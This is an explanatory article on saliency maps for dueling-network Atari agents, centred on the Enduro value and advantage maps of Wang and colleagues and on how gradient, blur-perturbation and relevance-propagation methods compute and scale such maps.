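# Saliency maps of value and advantage streams in Atari agents

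## Atari agents, the dueling network and the game of Enduro

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an image affects a chosen output of a neural network. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of the screen influence the choices of game-playing agents, which are programs that learn to choose actions from screen images and rewards. An early example appears in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, de Freitas and Lanctot, 2015), a Google DeepMind paper that introduced a network with two output streams. The first stream estimates how good the present situation is, and the second estimates how much each action matters. The paper includes saliency maps of both streams for the driving game Enduro and interprets them as showing that the first stream attends to the road and the second to cars on a collision course. How well the maps support this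 interpretation depends first on what the two outputs are.

The agents play games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Researchers run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that gives a learning program the screen and the reward. According to Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, these games are still the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. They add that agents often get high scores by relying on shortcuts. Agents overfit to particular visual cues and frequently fail when someone simplifies the game or changes its look. Researchers can therefore learn little from a score alone about what an agent uses on the screen.

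### Return, value and advantage

At each step the agent receives the most recent screen images, which make up the state *s*. It picks an action *a* from a fixed list and receives a reward *r*. The rule by which it picks is its policy. What it tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

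Three quantities follow from the return:

- The action value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards.
- The state value, V(s), is the average of Q over the available actions, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks it.
- The advantage, A(s, a), is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted in the same way. For an agent that always takes the best action, V equals the largest Q, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has zero or less.

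Suppose such an agent is driving up behind another car, and steering left, holding straight and steering right have action values of 48, 44 and 46. The state value is 48, and the advantages are 0, −4 and −2. On an empty road, the three action values might be 50.0, 50.1 and 50.0. The state value is then only slightly different, but the advantages are all close to zero. The dueling network exploits this second kind of situation.

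### The deep Q-network

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN) in 2015. Its input is a reduced version of the screen, and *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (Nadali and Ebadzadeh, 2021) describes the usual steps for producing it. The original frame has 210 by 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours. A program takes the larger value of each pixel over the current and previous frames, which compensates for the console's limited ability to draw moving objects. It then keeps only the brightness, shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four pictures so that the input captures motion. Each pixel of the small picture covers two and a half rows and almost two columns of the original, so a distant car may occupy only a few grey pixels.

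The network takes this stack and computes a Q for every action in a single pass. The agent usually takes the action with the largest Q but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. The algorithm trains the network on random samples of the agent's stored experiences. For each sample, it computes a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the largest Q in the next state, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this target and the Q of the action taken. The Q in the target comes from an older copy of the network, which the algorithm updates only periodically, because a target that changes with every adjustment makes learning unstable.

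Taking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Double DQN, a later variant, reduces this bias by using the current network to choose the next action and the older copy to estimate its value. Another family of agents has separate outputs for acting and evaluating. An actor returns a probability for each action, and a critic predicts the value of the state (Schleede, Hsieh and Share, 2018, *AA228 Final Report*).

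### The dueling network

The dueling network changes the architecture of a DQN but keeps its learning algorithm. The stack of frames passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time. The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 with a step of two, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 with a step of one. The third layer outputs 64 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Both streams take these numbers as input, and each has its own layer of 512 units. The value stream then produces a single output for V, while the advantage stream produces one for each action, of which Enduro has nine. Any difference between what the two streams respond to must therefore arise after the shared layers.

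The last step combines V and the advantages A into Q. The definition of the advantage suggests adding them, but different values of V and A can give the same Q. For example, adding 10 to V and subtracting 10 from every A leaves each Q unchanged. Training corrects only Q, so it does not favour one split over another. Wang and colleagues also found that the plain sum performed poorly in practice. Two other formulas remove the ambiguity by subtracting a number from every advantage before adding V. The table applies all three formulas to the action values 48, 44 and 46 from the example above.

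| Rule | Formula | V in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) | any number |
| Subtract the maximum | Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′) | 48 |
| Subtract the mean | Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean A(s, a′) | 46 |

Subtracting the maximum keeps V in line with its definition for an agent that takes the best action, but the published agents subtract the mean. Nadali and Ebadzadeh repeat the reason, which is that learning is steadier when the advantages need to change only as fast as their mean. Subtracting the maximum would make them compensate for every change in the best action's advantage. With the mean, however, V and A lose their original meaning, and the value output becomes the average of all the action values, including those of bad actions. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues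 (2026) stress this point, describing the two outputs as a baseline and residuals "despite the use of the terms 'value' and 'advantage'". The gap between this average and the true state value is the same for every action in a given state, but it differs from state to state. The raw outputs of the advantage stream are still not uniquely determined, since they can all rise or fall together without changing Q. Subtracting the mean doesn't change their order, so the agent can choose its action from the advantage stream alone.

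The argument for the design is that the choice of action hardly matters in many situations. Wang and colleagues observed that in Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. In the submarine shooter Seaquest, they found that a trained double DQN agent had an average state value of about 15, while the values of its best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04. An ordinary DQN has to learn the large shared value separately for each action, and small errors in it can reverse the order of the actions. In a dueling network, each correction to a Q-value also adjusts V, so what the agent learns from one action carries over to the others.

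"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests this idea in a small artificial world where the exact action values can be calculated. The world has three connected corridors, two vertical ones of 10 positions and a horizontal one of 50. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns the largest reward at the top right. It can move in four directions or do nothing. Harder versions have 10 and 20 actions instead of 5, and all the extra actions also do nothing. The networks only had to estimate the action values of a fixed, nearly optimal policy. With 5 actions, the dueling network and a conventional single-stream network learned at about the same speed. With 10 and 20, the dueling network had the smaller error, and the difference grew with the number of actions. This is the case most favourable to the idea, since the added actions are exact duplicates. The error was also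 measured on the action values, so it doesn't show what each stream had learned by itself.

On the real games, the 2016 version of the work compared the dueling network with a single-stream network of about the same size, trained in the same way. The dueling network scored higher on 43 of 57 games, and on 26 of the 30 games with 18 actions. But in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it scored 0.0, while the original double DQN scored 33.3. The dueling design later became a component of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN (*A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer*, 2026). However, when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a dueling network and a plain DQN on 57 games with current optimisation methods, the dueling network no longer outperformed the plain DQN.

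### Enduro

Larry Miller designed Enduro for Activision, which released it in 1983. The player drives in a long-distance race and has to overtake a set number of cars each day. The player's car sits near the bottom of a road that bends and narrows towards the horizon, with mountains beyond. The game draws only the edges of the road. Other cars appear small in the distance and grow as the player gains on them. An instrument panel below the road shows an odometer, the number of the day, and the number of cars still to pass, according to Activision's printed manual, *National Enduro Rules and Regulations* (1983).

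That last number starts at 200 on the first day and at 300 on every later one. It drops by one with each car the player overtakes, and green flags replace it once the quota is complete. The day then continues to its end before the next begins. A player who has not met the quota by daybreak is out of the race. Light and scenery show how much of the day remains. On icy stretches the car responds less to steering, fog hides the road ahead, and at night other cars are visible only as pairs of tail lights. In a version that Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt for research, experimenters can fix the conditions at dawn, day, sunset, night, fog or snow. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) lists the changing colours of the background and the cars among the game's visual distractions.

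A learning agent earns one point for each vehicle it overtakes, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Enduro*. Schleede and colleagues add that the agent loses a point when a car overtakes it, though its total cannot fall below zero. Activision scored the game in miles and days instead, so the panel does not show a running total of the agent's reward. The closest figure on the panel is the number of cars left to pass, which falls as the reward rises. An agent that misses its quota earns nothing more, so this number affects future reward and there is reason for a good estimate of V to depend on it.

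The nine actions combine steering with accelerating, braking or neither. The car keeps its speed when the player releases the accelerator, and in the current standard version of the environment each chosen action lasts four frames, about a fifteenth of a second. One different choice on an open road therefore changes little, which is an assumption used to justify the dueling design. Repeating the same choice can matter more. When Schleede and colleagues held a single action for a whole game, accelerating straight ahead earned 16 points and each of the other eight actions earned none. Running into the roadside loses time, as hitting another car does, though Miller advised players in the manual to choose the roadside over a collision with another car.

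The 2016 version of the dueling network paper reports Enduro scores under two starting conditions. In one, the game starts normally and the agent begins playing after up to 30 steps of doing nothing. In the other, the agent takes over from a point in a human expert's race, and only rewards earned after that point count.

| Player | Normal start | Start from a human's race |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0 | −81.8 |
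| Human | 860.5 | 740.2 |
| DQN | 729.0 | 626.7 |
| Double DQN | 1,211.8 | 1,216.6 |
| Dueling network | 2,258.2 | 2,077.4 |

The negative score fits the rule about being overtaken, since a random player who takes over a human's race has points to lose. A player who passed only the required cars each day would be on the fourth day with a score of 860, the fifth with 1,212 and the eighth with 2,258. These scores show that the network behind the Enduro maps drove well, though they date from 2016 and don't indicate what agents can do now.

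### Saliency maps and the word "attend"

Computing a saliency map requires a trained network, an input and a choice of output. For a dueling network, the output can be V or the advantage of one action, and the maps for the same frame can differ between them. Each map has the same shape as the input, so researchers can overlay it on the game screen in colour. Wang and colleagues did this in red, using a method that Karen Simonyan and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. The method measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

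Their caption describes the value stream as learning "to pay attention to the road". Nadali and Ebadzadeh later wrote that it learns to "keep an eye out on the road". In this literature, "attend" usually means only that the output is sensitive to the pixels in question. Some neural networks have a component called attention, which computes weights that favour some parts of the input over others, but the dueling network does not. A driver who attends to the road looks there rather than elsewhere, whereas the network's convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole of every frame.

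## How the value and advantage maps are computed

Three methods produce separate saliency maps for an Atari agent's value output and its action outputs. The first differentiates each output with respect to the input pixels. The second blurs patches of the screen and measures how the outputs change. The third works backwards through the network, dividing an output among the neurons and then the pixels. These methods compute different quantities, so they can mark different pixels for the same network and screen.

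### The gradient recipe

The red maps of Enduro are gradient maps. For every pixel, such a map gives the rate at which a chosen output changes as the pixel becomes slightly brighter. Wang and colleagues computed one map for V and one for the advantage of the action that the network ranks highest, here called a*:

value map = |∂V(s) / ∂s|

advantage map = |∂A(s, a*) / ∂s|

The state *s* contains all four stacked frames, so each map consists of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. A program obtains them as follows:

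1. It passes the four frames through the trained network and stores the activity of every layer.
2. It selects the output, either V or the largest of the advantages.
3. It works back from that output to the pixels with the chain rule, one layer at a time. Training uses the same calculation, called back-propagation, to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables.
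4. It takes the absolute value of each derivative.
5. It places the grey game frame in the green and blue channels of a colour picture and the map in the red channel.

Because of the last step, how red a spot looks depends partly on the brightness of the game frame underneath. A dark pixel with a large derivative looks red, a bright pixel with the same derivative looks nearly white, and a bright pixel with zero derivative looks cyan.

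The third step is simple for this network because its hidden neurons are rectifiers, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the backward pass, a rectifier passes the derivative on unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. For a given screen, each output is therefore a linear function of the pixels, and the derivatives are its coefficients. The function stays the same until a change in the screen switches a neuron on or off.

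Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, devised this recipe to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". They began with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

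S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at the given image

The map shows the size of each element of w. Simonyan and colleagues also described the pixels with the largest values as those that need to change least to affect the score most. For colour photographs, they kept the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's three channels, and they averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each image. They credited a similar earlier technique to Dominik Baehrens and colleagues (2010).

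"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its saliency maps on photographs from a 2013 competition, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. The pixels marked by the maps were expected to coincide with the object. Used as the starting point for a colour-based segmentation, the maps located objects with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the competition's winner, which had learned from the boxes. The classifier had never seen a box, so its gradients did carry information about location. Maps of V can't be checked this way, because nobody can draw a box around the part of an Enduro screen that makes the situation worth 50 points, and the success with photographs doesn't automatically carry over to them.

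### A road with two pixels

A network small enough to differentiate by hand shows what the recipe returns. Suppose the screen has two pixels, x₁ at the horizon and x₂ just ahead of the player's car. Each runs from 0 for empty road to 1 for a pixel that a car fills completely. There are two actions, and the two streams output:

V = 10 − 2x₁ − 3x₂

A(steer) = 4 · max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

A(stay) = 0.1

Traffic anywhere lowers the expected return. Steering is worthwhile only when a car covers more than half of the near pixel. The table gives the outputs and maps for two screens with the same traffic at the horizon (x₁ = 0.4).

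| | Road ahead nearly clear, x₂ = 0.1 | Car just ahead, x₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| A(steer) | 0 | 1.6 |
| A(stay) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest-ranked action | stay | steer |
| Value map (x₁, x₂) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Advantage map (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |

Wang and colleagues reported that, in Enduro, the value map marks the road whether or not a car is close, while the advantage map is blank until one is.

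The same numbers also limit what one can conclude from the pattern. V drops by 2.4 between the two screens, but the value map stays the same because it records slopes, not levels. The near pixel has a larger entry in the value map than the horizon does, so the value output is the more sensitive of the two to the car that the advantage map later highlights. The advantage map changes abruptly as the car approaches, jumping from (0, 0) to (0, 4) at x₂ = 0.525, where steering overtakes staying. Just below that point, the advantage of steering already depends on x₂, but the recipe differentiates the advantage of staying, which is constant.

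### Blurring a part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, replaced the derivative with an experiment on the image. Their agents have an actor and a critic that share one network, so they too have one output for value and another for action. The network receives a single grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at each step and keeps a memory of earlier ones. To test the location (i, j), the program mixes the frame I with a blurred copy of itself:

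I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(I) ⊙ M

Here ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The blur is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask M is a bell-shaped bump centred on (i, j), with a variance of 25. If the bump peaks at 1, the blurred copy makes up 61% of the mixture five pixels from the centre and 14% ten pixels away. A ball or a distant car at the centre blurs into its surroundings, while the rest of the frame stays sharp.

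The program runs the network on both frames and compares the outputs:

S_actor(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_critic(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π is the list of the actor's raw scores, one per action, before the network converts them to probabilities. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared changes. Suppose blurring one location changes three raw scores from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5, and lowers the critic's estimate from 6.5 to 6.1. The actor's saliency at that location is ½(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.20, and the critic's is ½(0.16) = 0.08.

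Greydanus and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred frames instead of 6,400. They enlarged the grid to the size of the game screen by interpolation and showed the actor's saliency in blue and the critic's in red. The smooth patches of colour in these pictures come partly from the wide mask and the interpolation, and two cars a few pixels apart cannot appear as separate spots.

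"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" blurs only the newest frame, so the agent's memory still holds information from the earlier, unblurred frames. An object whose position the network can infer from memory may not appear on the map. A dueling network receives four frames at once, so an experimenter has to decide whether to blur one of them or all four. If three stay sharp, they still show roughly where the object is.

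Greydanus and colleagues used a local blur, although gradients take less computation, because they found gradient maps hard to interpret. They explained that the gradient points towards the tiny pixel change that moves the output fastest, and that adding this change usually gives an image the game could never draw. A local blur has a clearer meaning because it only reduces certainty about what is at that spot. They preferred it to the older method of covering the spot with a grey square, which adds edges and a new colour. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) replied in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that the gradient's lack of physical meaning is not always a problem in practice. But they found plain gradients very noisy, and got their best results from guided backpropagation, a modified version that also discards negative signals at each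 rectifier on the way back.

A blurred frame is not a real game frame either, but the blur changes the input by a realistic amount. In the two-pixel road, setting a pixel to 0 imitates the blur by removing the car there. With a car just ahead, removing x₁ raises V by 0.8 and removing x₂ raises it by 2.7, so the critic's formula gives (0.32, 3.65). With the road ahead nearly clear, it gives (0.32, 0.05). The near pixel, x₂, is now much stronger than x₁ in the first map and weaker in the second, although the gradient map was (2, 3) both times. This is because a perturbation map depends on how much there is to remove. The formula also squares the change in V, so an effect 3.4 times as large produces a mark more than 11 times as strong.

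For the two advantages together, the actor's formula gives (0, 1.28) with the car ahead and (0, 0) without it. The two methods agree on the pattern but not on the amount. Extrapolating the slope of 4 gives a drop of 3.6 in A(steer) when x₂ falls from 0.9 to 0, but the real drop is 1.6 because the rectifier switches off at 0.5. Both methods return zero on the clear road because a tiny change is too small to create a car there and a removal can only take one away.

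The actor's formula has a weakness of its own, because it sums over all actions. If a blur raises each of three raw scores by 2, the saliency is ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6, yet the probabilities do not change at all, since they depend only on the differences between the scores. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared this formula with one that uses only the chosen action. The alternative comes from occlusion sensitivity, a method that covers square patches with a plain colour:

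S = 1 − q(I′)

In this formula, q(I′) is the value of the originally chosen action on the altered screen. After scaling, the formula gives the same map as q(I) − q(I′), the drop in that action's value. It did much better than the all-actions version in an automated check of whether maps depend on the network's final layer. However, it can't separate value from advantage, because a drop in Q can come from either part.

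Value and advantage can be separated using the Q-values alone. The published dueling network subtracts the mean advantage, so its value output equals the average of the Q-values. Subtracting that average from each Q-value gives the action's advantage relative to the mean advantage. In Enduro, an experimenter can blur a patch of the frame, record the nine Q-values, and compute the change in the value and the advantages without reading the network's internal outputs.

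### Dividing Q between the streams

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output as an amount to divide among the pixels, without altering either. Starting from the last layer, the program distributes this amount among the neurons that produced it, then distributes each neuron's portion among the neurons in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels.

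An ordinary DQN needs no special treatment, but the dueling network has a junction where V and the advantages combine into Q. One could run the procedure on each stream separately, starting from V and from A. The portions would then fail to add up to Q, because Q also contains the mean of the advantages. Huber, Schiller and André, in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published a rule for this junction in 2019. It keeps only the positive part of each contribution:

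V⁺ = max(0, V)

A⁺ = max(0, A(s, a) − mean A(s, a′))

Each stream then receives a portion of Q in proportion to its positive part:

portion for the value stream = Q · V⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺)

portion for the advantage stream = Q · A⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺)

With a car just ahead on the two-pixel road, V is 6.5 and the advantages are 1.6 for steering and 0.1 for staying, with a mean of 0.85. Steering is 0.75 above the mean, so its Q is 6.5 + 0.75 = 7.25. The value stream receives 6.5 of this and the advantage stream receives 0.75, or about 10%. On the clear road, V is 8.9 and staying is only 0.05 above the mean, so the advantage stream receives 0.05 of 8.95, or about 0.6%. Most of Q goes to the value stream even when the choice of action matters, because V is larger.

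When both parts are positive, as here, the rule just returns the parts themselves. It makes a difference when one of them is negative:

| V | Advantage minus mean | Q | Value stream receives | Advantage stream receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | nothing | nothing |

Huber and colleagues justify the last row by saying that nothing favours the action, so there is nothing to distribute. The second and fourth rows cannot occur for the agent's preferred action, since the largest of a set of numbers is never below their mean, so they matter only when someone asks about an action the agent rejected. The scheme also fits badly when the advantage is positive but Q is negative. If V is −5 and the preferred action is 2 above the mean, Q is −3, and the formula assigns this whole negative amount to the advantage stream,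 although the method aims to show only evidence in favour.

Below the junction, the same principle applies from neuron to neuron. A neuron's contribution to the one above is its activity times the connecting weight. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3, and its inputs contributed 4, 2 and −3. The standard rule, called the z⁺-rule, drops the negative contribution and divides the 3 in the ratio of 4 to 2, so the inputs receive 2, 1 and 0. For the convolutional layers, Huber and colleagues proposed a more selective variant that gives all the relevance to the largest contributor, so the inputs would receive 3, 0 and 0. They kept the z⁺-rule for the fully connected layers and for the final step to the pixels, where the selective rule would have left only a few scattered points. In their pictures, relevance that passed through the value stream is red and relevance that passed through the advantage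 stream is green.

Because no step creates or loses relevance, all the pixel values together add up to Q. This puts the red and green maps on a common scale, which gradient maps lack. However, the maps depend on what counts as a contribution. On the two-pixel road, cars only ever lower V, and its positive part comes entirely from the constant 10. The z⁺-rule ignores constants, and neither pixel contributes positively to V, so the rule can't assign the 6.5 to either pixel, even though V is sensitive to both. In a deep network, a car can still receive relevance if it activates hidden neurons that raise the output. But a relevance map shows what contributes to a high Q, so something that mainly lowers Q may be faint or missing.

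The rule for the first layer matters for a similar reason. Under the z⁺-rule, a black pixel always receives zero relevance because its value is zero. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which only the squared weights count at that layer, so a black pixel can receive as much relevance as a white one.

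### Cost, access and meaning

| Map | Number assigned to a pixel | Work for one map | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | change in the output per unit change in the pixel | one forward and one backward pass | the whole network |
| Perturbation | half the squared change in the outputs when the area around the pixel is blurred | one forward pass for the original frame and one for every location tested | inputs and outputs only |
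| Relevance | portion of Q assigned to the pixel | one forward and one backward pass | the whole network, with a rule for each type of layer |

The time perturbation takes depends almost entirely on the number of locations. Huber and colleagues measured how long one blur-based map of an 84 by 84 input took on a single graphics card. With circles of radius 1 pixel, one for every pixel, it took about 23 seconds. A radius of 2 requires a quarter as many circles, and the time fell to 5.8 seconds. With a radius of 10, it was 0.3 seconds. At these speeds, a video of 2,000 frames would take almost 13 hours at the finest setting and about 10 minutes at the coarsest. Newer hardware shortens both times but does not change their ratio, so anyone who maps whole games by blurring has to trade detail for speed.

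Perturbation works on any agent that can be run. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the usual term "model-agnostic" for methods that treat the agent as a black box. Gradient methods need a differentiable network, so they work on nearly every deep agent whose weights are available. Relevance propagation takes the most preparation. It needed a separate rule for a single addition in the dueling network, and a new type of layer may need another.

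The choice of method also affects how much of the saliency falls on objects. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of the table-tennis game Pong, some with two balls, and calculated what share of the saliency landed on the balls, paddles and other labelled objects. They used 50 agents for each version. Gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps and perturbation maps each put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. Relevance maps put the largest share on the objects, and Beylier and colleagues took this as a reason to use them as their main tool. Relevance maps are easier to read, but they may not be more faithful to the network. If a network is sensitive to empty parts of the screen, a map that leaves those parts dark is less accurate than one that highlights them.

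The smoothed form, SmoothGrad, reduces the graininess of plain gradients. Neighbouring pixels can have very different derivatives, which can change abruptly as neurons switch on and off. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and computes the gradient, repeats this many times (20 here), and averages the results. The map therefore describes slightly varied versions of the screen the agent saw rather than that exact screen.

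### From numbers to a picture

Turning the output of any of these methods into a picture requires choosing how to handle the signs of the numbers, the four frames of the stack and the scale. Each choice can change what a viewer sees.

Wang and colleagues took the absolute values of the gradients, which removes their signs. On the two-pixel road, the signed value map is (−2, −3) and the signed advantage map with a car ahead is (0, +4). The near pixel lowers V and raises the advantage of steering, but both effects appear as the same red in the published style. Rosynski and colleagues kept the signs, colouring positive gradients green and negative ones red. Signed gradients show the direction of each effect, but they can cancel when added across the stacked frames. In a network that responds to movement, an output may rise with a pixel's brightness in the newest frame and fall with its brightness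 one frame earlier. If the two derivatives are +3 and −3, their sum is zero and the moving object vanishes from the map. Adding the absolute values gives 6, and showing only the newest frame gives 3. Rosynski and colleagues showed only the newest frame for this reason, and drew the older frames separately when they wanted to see how those frames affected the output. Wang and colleagues' method gives four maps for each output, one per frame, but they do not describe how to merge them into one picture.

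It also includes no rule for scaling, the choice that most directly affects the Enduro pictures. A program has to convert derivatives of any size into a fixed range of brightness. It could divide each map by that map's own largest value. Suppose the advantage map for the clear two-pixel road contains a trace of noise, (0.001, 0.002), instead of being exactly (0, 0). This scaling turns it into (0.5, 1), which looks at least as strong as the map with a car ahead, where (0, 4) becomes (0, 1). If the program instead divides every map in the video by the same number, the noise stays black. The reported contrast between a dark advantage map on the open road and a bright one behind a car can therefore appear only if the two frames use the same scale, or nearly the same one.

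Rosynski and colleagues tried both approaches on agents for Seaquest and the brick-breaking game Breakout. Scaling each frame separately made the marks flash. Scaling over the whole video gave smoother transitions, and they found it the best way to compare the value and advantage streams. It also kept weak gradients faint, and they took such gradients as a sign that the agent had seldom met the situation. Even with one scale for the whole video, the two streams can be scaled together or separately. V is usually much larger than the differences between actions, and its derivatives may be larger too. A shared scale could therefore make the advantage map almost invisible, but separate scales hide which output is more sensitive.

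More recent work often reduces the map to a mask. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) followed Wang and colleagues' gradient method for agents with an actor and a critic in Starpilot, a spaceship shooter outside the Atari collection. They took the absolute values of the gradients and scaled each frame so that its 99th percentile became 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from darkening everything else. They counted every pixel above 0.1 as attended and greyed out the rest. The value masks covered large parts of the scene. The action masks were narrower, and for one of the two network designs they shrank from about 28% of the image at 64 by 64 pixels to about 18% at 112 by 112.

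Such a mask allows networks to be compared with a single number, but it discards the strength of the gradients. A pixel at 0.11 looks the same as a pixel at 1. Each frame is scaled separately, so multiplying all its gradients by a thousand would leave the mask unchanged. The covered area measures how evenly the sensitivity is spread, so faint, uniform gradients produce a larger mask than a few very strong peaks.

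## What the mathematics allows the two maps to mean

The labels "value" and "advantage" suggest that one Enduro map relates to how good the situation is and the other to the choice of action. The formula that combines the two streams shows how accurate these labels are.

### What the two outputs are

Averaging the network's combining formula over all the actions confirms that V is the mean of the Q-values, because the advantage terms cancel:

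mean Q(s, a) = V(s) + mean A(s, a) − mean A(s, a′) = V(s)

This holds however well or badly the network plays. Taking V away from Q leaves the advantage with its mean removed, or centred advantage:

A(s, a) − mean A(s, a′) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Both quantities are identifiable, which means that the Q-values determine them completely. Two networks with the same Q-values must have the same value map. The raw advantage outputs are not identifiable, since they can also contain an amount c(s) that is the same for every action:

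A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + c(s)

Here c(s) can be any function of the screen.

The averaging already affects what the value map can mean. On the two-pixel road with a car just ahead (x₂ = 0.9), the formula gives

Q(steer) = 8.95 − 2x₁ − x₂

Q(stay) = 11.05 − 2x₁ − 5x₂

Steering is the better action, and its Q has a sensitivity of 2 to the horizon and 1 to the car ahead. For an agent that is going to steer, the horizon therefore affects the expected return more than the car does. The value map shows 2 for the horizon and 3 for the car, because V also averages in what happens if the agent stays behind the car.

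The advantage map also does not match its label. Under the usual definition, the best action's advantage is always zero for an agent that takes it, so a map of its derivative would be black for the whole game. The published map can show something only because the network measures advantages from a different baseline.

### A shift that leaves the agent unchanged

Wang and colleagues wrote their saliency formula for the raw output of the highest-ranked action. The gradient of that output is the gradient of the centred advantage plus the gradient of c(s), and the second term does not affect how the agent plays.

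Adding 5x₁ to both advantage outputs of the two-pixel road also raises their mean by 5x₁, so every Q-value and every choice stays the same. But the raw advantage map now has a 5 at the horizon, which is more than the value map has there.

| Quantity differentiated | Road ahead nearly clear, x₂ = 0.1 | Car just ahead, x₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| V | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Q of the best action | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
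| Raw advantage | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Raw advantage after adding 5x₁ | (5, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Centred advantage, before or after | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

The third and fourth rows describe the same driver, but a viewer would conclude from the third that the advantage stream does not respond to the horizon and from the fourth that it does. Subtracting the mean before differentiating removes the problem without retraining. The centred entry is 2 rather than 4 because steering's own advantage makes up half of the mean. With signs restored, the value gradient (−2, −3) and the centred advantage gradient (0, +2) add up to the gradient of the best Q, (−2, −1). The published style drops the signs, which hides this partial cancellation.

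Training does little to keep c(s) constant across states. When the algorithm corrects the Q of one of Enduro's nine actions, it pushes that action's raw output one way with a strength of 8/9 and each of the others the opposite way with a strength of 1/9. These pushes sum to zero, so training doesn't directly correct the average of the raw outputs, which depends on the random starting weights and on changes in the layers below.

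This makes a dark advantage map better evidence than a bright one. If the raw map is black on an open road, either c(s) is nearly flat there or its gradient cancels that of the centred advantage at every pixel, which is unlikely. A bright patch on a nearby car could come from either c(s) or the centred advantage. Wang and colleagues did not publish a centred map that would distinguish the two.

Image classifiers have the same freedom. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. They concluded that individual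 logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Differentiating the logarithm of a probability avoids the problem, because the result is the logit's gradient minus a weighted average of all the logits' gradients, which cancels the added function. Centring an advantage is the same operation with equal weights.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in VGG19, a large image classifier. After a deliberate alteration, heat maps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while maps based on the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) works through the algebra and shows that gradients of the logits and gradients of the probabilities can give very different maps.

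Such examples prove that a misleading shift is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some evidence that it does not. Gradient methods in that study located the relevant part of an image better when they explained logits, although their results fluctuated.

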